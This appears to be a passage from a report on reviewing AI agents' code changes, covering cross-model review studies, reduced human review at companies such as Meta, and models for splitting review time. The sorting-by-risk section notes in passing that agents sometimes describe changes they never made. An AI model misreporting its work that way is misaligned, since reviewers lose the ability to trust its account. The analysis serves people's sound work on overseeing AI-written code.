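If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects and their misses are unrelated, only 16% escape both. If they miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing. The same reasoning applies when a model reviews its own code, because it can repeat its misunderstanding in the review, as it can in its tests. Zietsman argues that such a review is circular without a specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 872 of them the same agent wrote and reviewed it.

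In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and had Claude and models from other companies look for them. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, and one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. Repeated reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by Claude and another company's model shared 37% to 46%.

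That supports using a second company's model, but two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and on those Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. The texts were in Korean, and Song couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output. Models from different companies also shared some weaknesses. Both reviewers in the mixed pair missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were unrelated.

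Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the reviewer's strength mattered a great deal. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 competition-style programming problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer then returned a final version without running any code.

| Author | Pass rate without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
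|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. When the weaker model revised the stronger one's solutions, it broke 13 correct ones and repaired three. That risk is specific to reviewers that rewrite code without testing it. If the reviewer had only commented, someone would have had to spend time rejecting 13 bad suggestions.

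Choosing a strong reviewer helps more reliably than choosing another company's model. Paina and colleagues found that agents from different vendors reported similar mixes of bugs. In Zietsman's table, Claude and Codex, which come from different companies, missed the same two bugs. In 19 of the table's 20 results, the reviewer caught the bug in either none or all of five runs, so running the same reviewer again would have added almost nothing. A different model sometimes helped, and a written rule would probably have helped with every bug.

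### Ten minutes and an AI approval

Suppose a person has ten minutes to decide whether to accept an agent's change that has passed its tests and an AI review. Shen and colleagues found that 16.7% of the Django patches that passed the benchmark's original tests failed the stricter ones, which is 167 wrong patches in every 1,000. At the rates in their experiment, Opus 5.5 at medium effort would accept 79 of those 167, along with 785 of the 833 correct patches. About 9% of the approved patches would be wrong. If half of the patches were wrong before the AI review, a third of the approved ones would be.

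Judging five AI comments at two minutes each would use up the ten minutes. A reviewer would do better to skim them for any that describe wrong behaviour, since the model may have described a real defect and still approved the change.

Human and AI reviewers may notice the same defects, so it matters how the person spends the rest of the time. Suppose a quick read finds a fifth of all defects. If the defects the person finds are unrelated to those the model finds, the 9% chance of a defect falls to about 7.5%. If the person notices only what the model would also have noticed, the chance stays at 9%. Rechecking the arithmetic in the refund code is therefore a poor use of that time. The person could instead ask whether the company counts calendar days or hours, and whether a family that wants to shorten its stay has any way to do so.

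## What happened when teams reviewed less

Many teams have already cut back on human review, some on purpose and others because agents produced changes faster than anyone could read them. If review stops many defects, these teams should have seen more defects escape. Their records provide a partial check on this and also show how much review still happens.

### Who reviews agents' changes

Duma and colleagues looked for review comments on 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found none on 61%. Among the pull requests that were reviewed, AI alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. A person visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

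The 61% depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. Some of the projects also had human-written pull requests for comparison, and there only 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review. In the remaining projects the figure works out at 74%. Within the same projects, agents' work did not get less review than people's:

| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
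|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had a recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Of those, AI reviewers only | 58% | 53% |
| Of those, people only | 8% | 25% |
| Of those, both | 34% | 22% |
| A person took part (share of all) | 30% | 31% |

People took part in agents' and human-written pull requests about equally often, but about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and are not adjusted for the size of the changes.

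The count also misses anyone who reads a change and approves it without writing anything. That could be a lot of people, since silent approvals covered about half of all pull requests at the company described below.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and that the rate was far lower still for automated accounts. They worry that people will approve research code they don't understand, and propose that independent auditors question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help.

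A rate per line gives most weight to whoever adds the most lines. Suppose ten people each add 1,000 lines and get ten comments each, while one automated account adds 90,000 lines and gets 90. The project gets 1.9 comments per 1,000 lines, but the average is 9.2 if every contributor counts equally. So the rate per line can fall even when people review one another as carefully as before, though it does mean that users are running many lines that hardly anyone commented on.

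### A company that ordered doubled output

The most detailed record of a team reviewing less comes from a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

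By the tenth month, the company had doubled its pull requests per active developer, from an average of 21 a month to 44. By the end, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. AI reviewers went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle:

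| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

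Reading did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its worst and was about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because more changes bypassed these reviewers.

### Whether more fixes followed

The evidence is mixed on whether thinner review let many more defects through, which should have led developers to undo or repair more changes. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose about 1.4-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, so their share fell slightly. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, more than any other type of pull request. But the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects that developers finally had time for. They also classified pull requests partly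 by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which may have inflated the count by making fixes easier to recognise.

A more careful test found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. Defects in the AI-written code could explain the difference, but so could workload. Developers who use agents heavily may be busier that week, and busy people open more pull requests of every kind.

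To separate the two explanations, the researchers used new features as a placebo outcome, one that defects should not affect. If an AI-written change is faulty, its author has to fix it but has no particular reason to start another feature. If the author is just busy, both fixes and new features should rise. New features were also 4.8 points more likely. The researchers estimated the excess of fixes over features at 0.3 points, presumably in a separate calculation, since subtraction gives 0.5. The 0.3-point excess is well within chance (p = 0.78). The p-value implies that the data are consistent with anything from about 1.8 points fewer fixes to 2.4 points more, on a base rate of 45.5%. After 14 days the estimate was 0.6 points, again not significant.

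He and colleagues call this result suggestive because they had no record of which files each pull request changed. Some fixes counted as follow-ups might be unrelated to the earlier change, and fixes by the original developer's colleagues weren't counted. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible.

The placebo has a weakness too, because the fix for something an agent left out can look like a new feature. In the cottage example, a developer who discovers that customers never get their confirmation email might well open a pull request called "Send confirmation email after refund". The method would count that as a new feature and subtract it. Missing behaviour is one of the more common kinds of defect, so the 0.3-point figure could be too low.

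This test also doesn't measure the effect of reviewing less. It compares AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, and both kinds were about equally likely to get a human review. If thinner review had let more defects into everyone's work, fixes would have risen after both kinds of change, and the difference would still be close to zero. The test gives evidence on whether AI-written code needed more repair than other code at this company. Only the company-wide trends are relevant to the effect of reviewing less, and those are much harder to interpret.

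### Firms that sent more changes back

At other firms, reviewers took longer and asked for more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI tools. The August version of the paper concludes that agents created a bottleneck in code review.

Firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after adopting agents, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Reviewers requested changes on nearly twice the share of pull requests and left 35% more comments on each. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%. The rate at which firms completed tasks and larger features did not change significantly. The average time from submission to merge was 7.03 days before adoption and 10.48 days after, according to TechRadar's *AI agents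 are great at writing new code*.

Together, the growth in pull requests and in comments per pull request implies about 66% more review comments, but AI reviewers wrote 23% of comments by March 2026. If the 35% growth in comments per pull request includes AI comments, and AI reviewers had written almost none before, people wrote only about 27% more. The additional reviewers would have covered much of that increase.

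These results show what the firms would have risked by reviewing less. When reviewers send back twice the share of changes, at least some of those changes probably contain defects, though earlier studies suggest that most objections concern maintainability. The firms' data are also consistent with review having kept quality up. Jellyfish, the engineering analytics company that supplied the data, summarized an earlier version of the paper, which covered 100,000 engineers, as showing that code quality did not seem to suffer. This is weak support, because the summary covers AI coding tools in general and Jellyfish's customers want to hear that their AI spending is safe.

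Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to ease if AI-written code improves enough to need less manual review, but that their data did not yet show this. The data end in March 2026, and agents have improved a good deal since then.

### Meta's low-risk changes

Under pressure from the growing volume of code, Meta has deliberately dropped human review, but only for changes it considers safe. Adams and colleagues report that lines per diff doubled and diffs per developer rose by 51%, so each developer produced about three times as many lines. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to agents.

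Meta's RADAR system puts each diff through several filters. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A model then scores how likely the diff is to cause a production incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and accepts it only if the reviewer is at least 80% confident and every part of the diff belongs to a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests. A recurring AI task, such as one that simplifies old code, qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. A person reviews anything that fails.

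RADAR examined more than 535,000 diffs and merged more than 331,000 of them. The diffs it examined had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other diffs.

Much of that gap must come from RADAR choosing safer diffs. Meta describes a risk score that can catch 60% of the diffs that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all diffs. With a score that good, incidents are about 13 times as common in the flagged tenth as in the rest. RADAR picks from the lower-risk diffs and then filters again, so its diffs should have a very low incident rate even if its review added nothing.

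The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it was because they count every diff it examined, including about 200,000 it did not merge. Some of those may never have reached the shared code, and those could not have been reverted. If none of the 200,000 reached it, the true revert rate was a little over half that of other diffs instead of a third. Meta later widened eligibility from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, but the paper gives only overall ratios for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether reverts rose after the change.

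The strongest evidence is in a footnote, which is worded slightly ambiguously but seems to mean that experts at Meta examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That judgement relies on the hindsight of people inside the company, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. Still, together with the low revert rate, it makes a fairly good case that reading diffs of this kind gives little assurance per hour. It doesn't justify leaving a new refund feature unread, because the AI reviewer is supposed to send any change that needs human judgement about business rules to a person.

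### Figures from vendors

Most of the more alarming figures on review workload come from companies that sell products to reduce it. Harness (2026), which sells a platform for testing and releasing software, surveyed 700 engineers and managers. Of these, 81% thought developers spent more time on code review since adopting AI tools, and 28% put the increase above 30%. GitLab, which sells a similar platform, surveyed 1,528 people and found that 85% thought AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to checking it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*.

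These surveys agree with the independent studies that the review load has grown, but they don't measure escaped defects. CodeRabbit's *AI pair programming in the agentic SDLC* argues that overloaded reviewers skim and let defects through. This is plausible, but the company sells an AI reviewer as the solution. Its figure of 1.7 times as many issues, which LogRocket's *AI coding tools shift bottleneck to review* repeats, counts issues in pull requests, so a reviewer may have caught any of them before the merge.

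New Relic's survey comes closer, because it asked about repairs to code already in production. But its figure of "up to a third of their week" is a maximum that engineers estimated from memory, and the survey didn't compare it with the time they spent repairing unchecked human code.

Dubach cites widely quoted data on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and their review time rose by 91%. But the standard measures of software delivery, which usually include how often a release causes a failure, did not change.

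Favorable results from vendors need the same caution. Ng reports 20% fewer bugs per developer with AI review in *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput*. But the users' pull requests were also 82% smaller than non-users', so the two groups were probably not doing the same work in the same way.

### Why the trends can't isolate review

Suppose 10 of every 100 changes at a company contain a defect and reviewers catch half, so five escape. A year later the company has a better agent, and only six in 100 changes contain a defect, but it has also cut back on review, and people catch only one of the six. Five still escape, whereas only three would have if reviewers still caught half. A manager who sees the same escape rate might wrongly conclude that the lost reviews were worthless. If the company now merges three times as many changes, 15 defects reach customers instead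 of five.

The effect of less review is hard to isolate at the company that doubled its output, because much else changed at the same time. AI reviewers arrived as human review declined, agents took over most of the coding, and Anthropic released three new models. Switching agents alone could outweigh the effect of review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that, against the same baseline, the odds of a revert were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. If 2% of changes at the baseline are reverted, that is 1% for the best agent and 2.6% for the worst.

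Less review can also hide the defects it lets through. People find old defects while reading new changes, so if they read less, they will find fewer, and the company will record fewer fixes and reverts for a while. A missing permission check does not show up in these figures until someone at the company notices it, and an attacker may find it first.

Random assignment would remove most of these problems. A company could take the changes that qualify to skip human review, send a random half to a person anyway, and compare the outcomes. Both halves would come from the same agents in the same months. None of the studies here did this. Meta could do it quickly, because RADAR examines up to 25,000 changes a day, and about 43,000 in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reverts from 10 to 12 per 1,000 changes. Serious incidents are rarer, so a rise in them would take longer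 to detect. A team that merges 100 changes a week would need about 16 years to detect the same rise in reverts, so its own revert rate is almost no help in deciding whether it has cut review too far.

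## Dividing limited hours among the checks

A team can work out how to divide its review hours even if it can't tell from its own revert rate whether it reviews enough. It needs a rough idea of how common each kind of defect is, how much harm it would do, and how quickly each check finds it. Even guesses can rule out some common ways of spending the time.

### When two checks miss the same defects

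Suppose a reader misses 40% of the defects of some kind and a tester misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, the tester misses half of what got past the reader, so 20% of the defects (0.4 × 0.5) escape both. In general, the share of defects that escapes a set of independent checks is the product of the shares that each check misses.

Misses are rarely unrelated, because some defects are hard for everybody to find. Suppose half of the defects are easy and half are hard. The reader misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the tester misses 20% and 80%, so on average they still miss 40% and 50%. Both people miss 2% of the easy defects (0.1 × 0.2) and 56% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.8), or 29% overall. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 20% (0.4 × 0.5).

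Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general form:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A\, m_B + \mathrm{Cov}(m_A, m_B)$$

In the first term, $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average miss rates. The covariance, 0.09 in the example, measures whether the defects that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. It can be negative, in which case fewer defects escape both checks than the product $m_A m_B$ predicts. If the tester missed 80% of the defects the reader finds easy and 20% of those the reader finds hard, 11% would escape both.

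Running the same check twice can't reduce the chance of missing a fault below the product of the two rounds' miss rates, because faults that are hard to find the first time are hard to find the second time too. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two rounds of either of two checks would improve reliability equally, one round of each will improve it more. With several such checks, spreading the effort as evenly as possible is best.

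They illustrated this with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters planted eight faults in each program, drawn from faults they had come across at signalling contractors. Of the computer science students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 ran functional tests.

| Checks | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|
| One reading | 42.6% |
| One round of testing | 48.3% |
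| Two readings | 24.4% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% |
| One reading and one round of testing | 18.9% |

No student did both a reading and a test, so the last three rows are calculated from how often the students missed each fault. Adding a test to a reading cuts the escaped faults by more than half, but it takes a second person's time. Two readings are a fairer comparison, and a reading plus a test leaves a little over a fifth fewer faults than two readings do.

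In the first program, the mixed pair missed 19.9% of the faults, slightly more than the 19.4% expected if the misses were unrelated. In the second, it missed 17.9%, compared with an expected 21.7%. One fault in the second program escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. A rule for labelling train routes partly explained these differences. Readers missed 70% of the faults that involved it and testers missed 29%, while for the other faults readers missed 33% and testers 55%. As in Juristo and colleagues' experiments, such patterns may not carry over to another program.

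Each person added to the same check contributes less than the one before. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes an experiment in which Porter and colleagues compared inspections by one, two and four people. Two inspectors did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two.

### One hour on the refund change

A simple model of diminishing returns assumes that each minute of a check finds the same fraction, λ, of the defects that remain. After $t$ minutes the check has found a share $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of them. If λ is 0.015 per minute, that is 26% after 20 minutes, 45% after 40 and 59% after an hour. If the expected number of defects is $n$ and each would cost $c$, the next minute removes about this much harm:

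$$n \, c \, \lambda \, e^{-\lambda t}$$

The reviewer should spend the next minute on the check where it would remove the most harm. If another minute would remove $60 of harm on one check and only $20 on another, moving a minute from the second to the first gains about $40. At the best split, therefore, another minute would remove the same amount of harm on every check in use.

The expected harm below for the refund change is based on the invented figures in the first section, and the values of λ are also invented.

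| Flaw | Expected harm | How the reviewer looks for it | λ per minute | Harm removed per minute at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | $5,000 | Reads the code for who may cancel what | 0.015 | $75 |
| Wrong deadline | $600 | Cancels 13, 14 and 15 days ahead | 0.15 | $90 |
| Unsent email | $300 | Cancels a booking and opens the mailbox | 0.2 | $60 |
| Duplicated routine | $160 | Searches for older code that does the same job | 0.1 | $16 |

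The reviewer checks the deadline first because it is so quick to test, although its expected harm is only about an eighth of the permission fault's. After a little over a minute, the value of another minute on the deadline has fallen to $75, the same as for permissions, so the reviewer begins dividing time between the two. Once both have fallen to $60, the reviewer starts checking the email as well. By the end of the hour, the reviewer has spent 51 minutes on permissions, six on the deadline and three on the email. Another minute on any of them would remove about $35 of expected harm, compared with $16 for the search for duplicated code, so the reviewer never does that search.

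This split removes about $3,160 of the $6,060 expected harm. Spending the whole hour on permissions would remove nearly as much, $2,970, while giving each of the four flaws 15 minutes would remove only $1,950. A reviewer can therefore get most of the benefit by picking the right flaw to concentrate on. The split depends on the guessed costs. If a missing permission check would cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, it would get 19 minutes instead of 51. Large differences in cost are realistic, though. Wagner cites an estimate by Boehm and Basili that at most 10% of defects cause about 90% of downtime.

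The model also omits setup time. If the reviewer needs ten minutes to set up a working copy of the booking system, the best use of the remaining 50 minutes removes about $2,790, less than an hour of reading for permission faults would remove. The quick tests become worthwhile again if the agent prepares the copy.

The best way to divide the hour depends heavily on the kind of change. Suppose the agent wrote a throwaway script that counts last year's cancellations for a meeting, and the script runs on a copy of the data. The total has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost perhaps $100, so the expected harm is $30. Comparing the total with a figure somebody already knows, again at a λ of 0.15, removes $4.50 of expected harm a minute at first. The reviewer's time costs $1.67 a minute at $100 an hour, so after about seven minutes, further checking costs more than the harm it removes.

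Suppose the refund change also rewrites the code that sends money to customers' cards, and there is a 10% chance that the new code sometimes pays a customer twice. That fault would cost $40,000, and looking for it has a λ of 0.03.

| Minutes spent on | Refund change | Refund change that rewrites payment code | Throwaway script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 51 | 26 | – |
| Double payments | – | 29 | – |
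| Wrong deadline or total | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Unsent email | 3 | 1 | – |
| Duplicated code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for other work | 0 | 0 | 53 |

In the payment case, the last minute of the hour still removes $50 of harm, and about $5,800 of the original $10,060 remains afterward, which is a strong argument for a second hour.

That hour would be better spent on a different check, because the model is too optimistic about long sessions. It assumes that all defects of one kind are equally hard to find, but reviewers find the easy ones first, so λ falls as the session continues. Littlewood and colleagues' advice to spread effort also applies here. Even in the 51 minutes on permissions, the reviewer would probably find more by spending half the time reading the code and half trying to cancel strangers' bookings.

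### Estimating what is left

Two people who check the same code separately can estimate how many defects neither of them found. The method comes from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones are in the next catch.

Suppose a reader finds 8 defects, a tester finds 6, and 3 of them are the same. The tester found 3 of the reader's 8, or 37.5%. If the tester is just as good at finding the rest, then the tester's 6 defects are 37.5% of the total, and the total is 16:

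$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{8 \times 6}{3} = 16$$

Together they have found 8 + 6 − 3 = 11 defects, so about 5 are left.

The estimate is too low when both people tend to find the same easy defects. If there are 10 easy defects and 10 hard ones, and two people each find 6 of the easy ones and 1 of the hard ones on average, they will have about 3.7 defects in common. That gives an estimate of 7 × 7 / 3.7, or about 13 defects in total. They have found about 10, so the estimate implies that about 3 are left, when the true number is about 10. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy defects, which makes both people look more thorough than they are. A problem that neither would ever notice, such as the family that can't shorten its stay, doesn't affect the estimate.

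The estimated number of defects can also be too high. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, point out that reviewers who specialise in different kinds of defect find fewer in common. A smaller overlap inflates the estimate, so it is least reliable for the pairs of checks that work best together.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of reviewers in 48 settings, with 1,000 runs of each. The formula that worked best was Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers and puts the total in the example at about 15. When all defects were equally easy to find and the reviewers found many of the same ones, the typical estimate was exactly right. When difficulty varied widely, it was between a quarter and a half too low, even if the overlap was fairly large. When the two rarely found the same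 defect, it was usually more than 70% too low. Even so, using the estimate to decide whether to inspect again led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting again.

Briand and colleagues tried such formulas on inspections in which software professionals at NASA read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be low, and they were inaccurate with fewer than four readers. Briand and colleagues also cite a study in which inspectors' own guesses about how much they had found were about right on average. Basili and Selby found the same for code readers, but not for functional testers.

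An agent's change will often contain only one or two defects, which is too few for any of these formulas. A team could have two people separately check the same 20 changes and add up the results. This doubles the hours, so it is better suited to occasional tests of the review process than to routine use. If the two people work in a similar way, the team should treat the estimate as a minimum. The team has good reason to continue if the estimate is five remaining defects, but only weak reason to stop if it is zero.

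### Sorting changes by risk

A team has to decide which changes get review time before dividing that time among checks. Sorting changes by risk is a compromise between reading every line, which few teams have time for, and reading almost none, which requires unusually thorough automatic checks.

Danjou (2026) reports in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that engineers at his company, Mergify, each opened 1.7 pull requests per working day in 2025 and were on course for 2.7 in 2026. He would reserve careful review for changes that alter behaviour, touch interfaces that other code relies on, or are hard to undo. He would spot-check a refactor that passes its tests, and automatically merge an update to an outside library if it passes the tests and a security scan and its release notes show nothing worrying. He argues that if a team doesn't trust its tests enough to merge trivial changes automatically,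 the problem is its testing rather than its review. Mergify sells merge automation, so it benefits if others follow this advice.

Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, gives some of the sorting work to the person who submits the code. Each pull request should state its purpose in a sentence or two, give evidence that it works, name its risk tier and the parts that AI wrote, and point to one or two places that need human judgement. If a change touches login, payments, secrets or untrusted input, he wants a person to consider how an attacker could abuse it and a security tool to examine it. The refund change would need both because it moves money.

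Letting authors choose the tier is risky when the author is an agent, because agents sometimes describe changes they never made. Fixed rules about which files a change touches, like those Meta uses to exclude sensitive code, are harder to get wrong. A team can also send a random sample of its low-risk changes to a careful reviewer. If all the changes in a sample of 60 are clean, probably no more than about 5% of the low-risk changes contain a defect that this reviewer would notice.

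These tiers are guesses at $n \times c$, the expected harm. They leave out λ, how quickly a check finds the defect. A refactor of the price calculations is risky, but if a tool compares it with the old version, a person may need only minutes to review it. A small change to the rules for simultaneous bookings might take hours to check.

Developers seem to consider λ when they decide what to hand to an agent. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate tasks that were low-stakes, dull or easy to verify. One liked using Claude "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". More than half thought they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, although some took "fully" to mean no checking and others took it to mean light checking. They were using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4,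 and the share would probably be higher with current models.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others. Nine of the 13 read every change the agent made, and seven of those nine also ran the program or its tests. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code but watched what the program did and questioned the agent's decisions, such as installing extra libraries. This may have been sensible, because people who don't know the code well are slow to find defects by reading it. Eight survey respondents considered agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, and none considered them suitable.

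Calling a change "easy to verify" can mislead, however, because λ differs between the defects in a single change. Anyone can see in a minute whether a login page works, but doing so barely helps them find out whether the page also lets in people who shouldn't have access.

Evidence that sorting by risk works is mostly opinion. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (July 2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used AI models to sort the claims in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how AI affects review. Practitioners often argued that a heavier load makes people read less carefully, but they disagreed about whether a formal review policy slows a team down. The researchers propose that a policy shortens waits if people must sign off only on changes that matter, and lengthens them if people must sign off on everything. The sources over-represent enthusiasts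 and vendors, and the study did not measure how many defects escape review.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests on GitHub without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. That could mean that many projects now review everything in much the same way, without sorting. But the comparison depends on whether the developer who asked the agent for the change counts as an independent reviewer. If so, agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones, and if not, they get less.

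### Which check goes first

If the checks are independent, their order doesn't affect which defects escape, but it does affect how many hours the review takes. When an early check rejects a change, reviewers don't have to spend time on the later checks until the agent has fixed it.

Suppose check A takes $a$ minutes and rejects a share $p$ of changes, and check B takes $b$ minutes and rejects a share $q$. Doing A first takes $a + (1-p)b$ minutes on average, and doing B first takes $b + (1-q)a$. A should go first if

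$$\frac{a}{p} < \frac{b}{q}$$

The check that takes the fewest minutes per rejection should go first. In an invented example, trying out a change takes ten minutes and rejects 20% of changes, while reading it takes 40 minutes and rejects 25%. Trying it out therefore takes 50 minutes per rejection, and reading takes 160. Trying it out first takes an average of 42 minutes per change, compared with 47.5 for reading first. Automatic checks should nearly always come before both because they need so little human time.

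Using the software before reading the code also lets a reviewer read more selectively. A reviewer who has cancelled a booking 14 days ahead and checked the mailbox doesn't need to trace those two paths through the code. They can concentrate on what the test session couldn't show, such as the permission rules and what happens when the payment service fails.

There is also a case for reading the code before testing it. *Focusing Testing by Using Inspection and Product Metrics* (2014) proposes an approach called In²Test, which uses inspection results to focus testing on certain parts of the system or types of defect. This works only if the defects that reviewers find by reading are a good guide to where the others are, which is uncertain. A reviewer who tests first can get some of the same benefit by running another test whenever the reading raises a suspicion, which takes only a minute or two.

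A reviewer who reads the code last may assume that the earlier checks have dealt with everything. NASA's developers read less carefully when they expected testing to follow, and knowing that a change has already passed its tests could have the same effect. Giving the reviewer a specific question that no earlier check has answered, such as who can trigger a refund, should help.

Whichever check comes last will also look less productive than it is. Wagner notes that techniques find defects more easily early on, when there are more of them to find. If code has 16 defects and two checks each find half of the defects that reach them, the first check will find 8 and the second will find 4. A team comparing these counts might conclude that the second check is half as good and drop it, although swapping the order would have reversed the counts.
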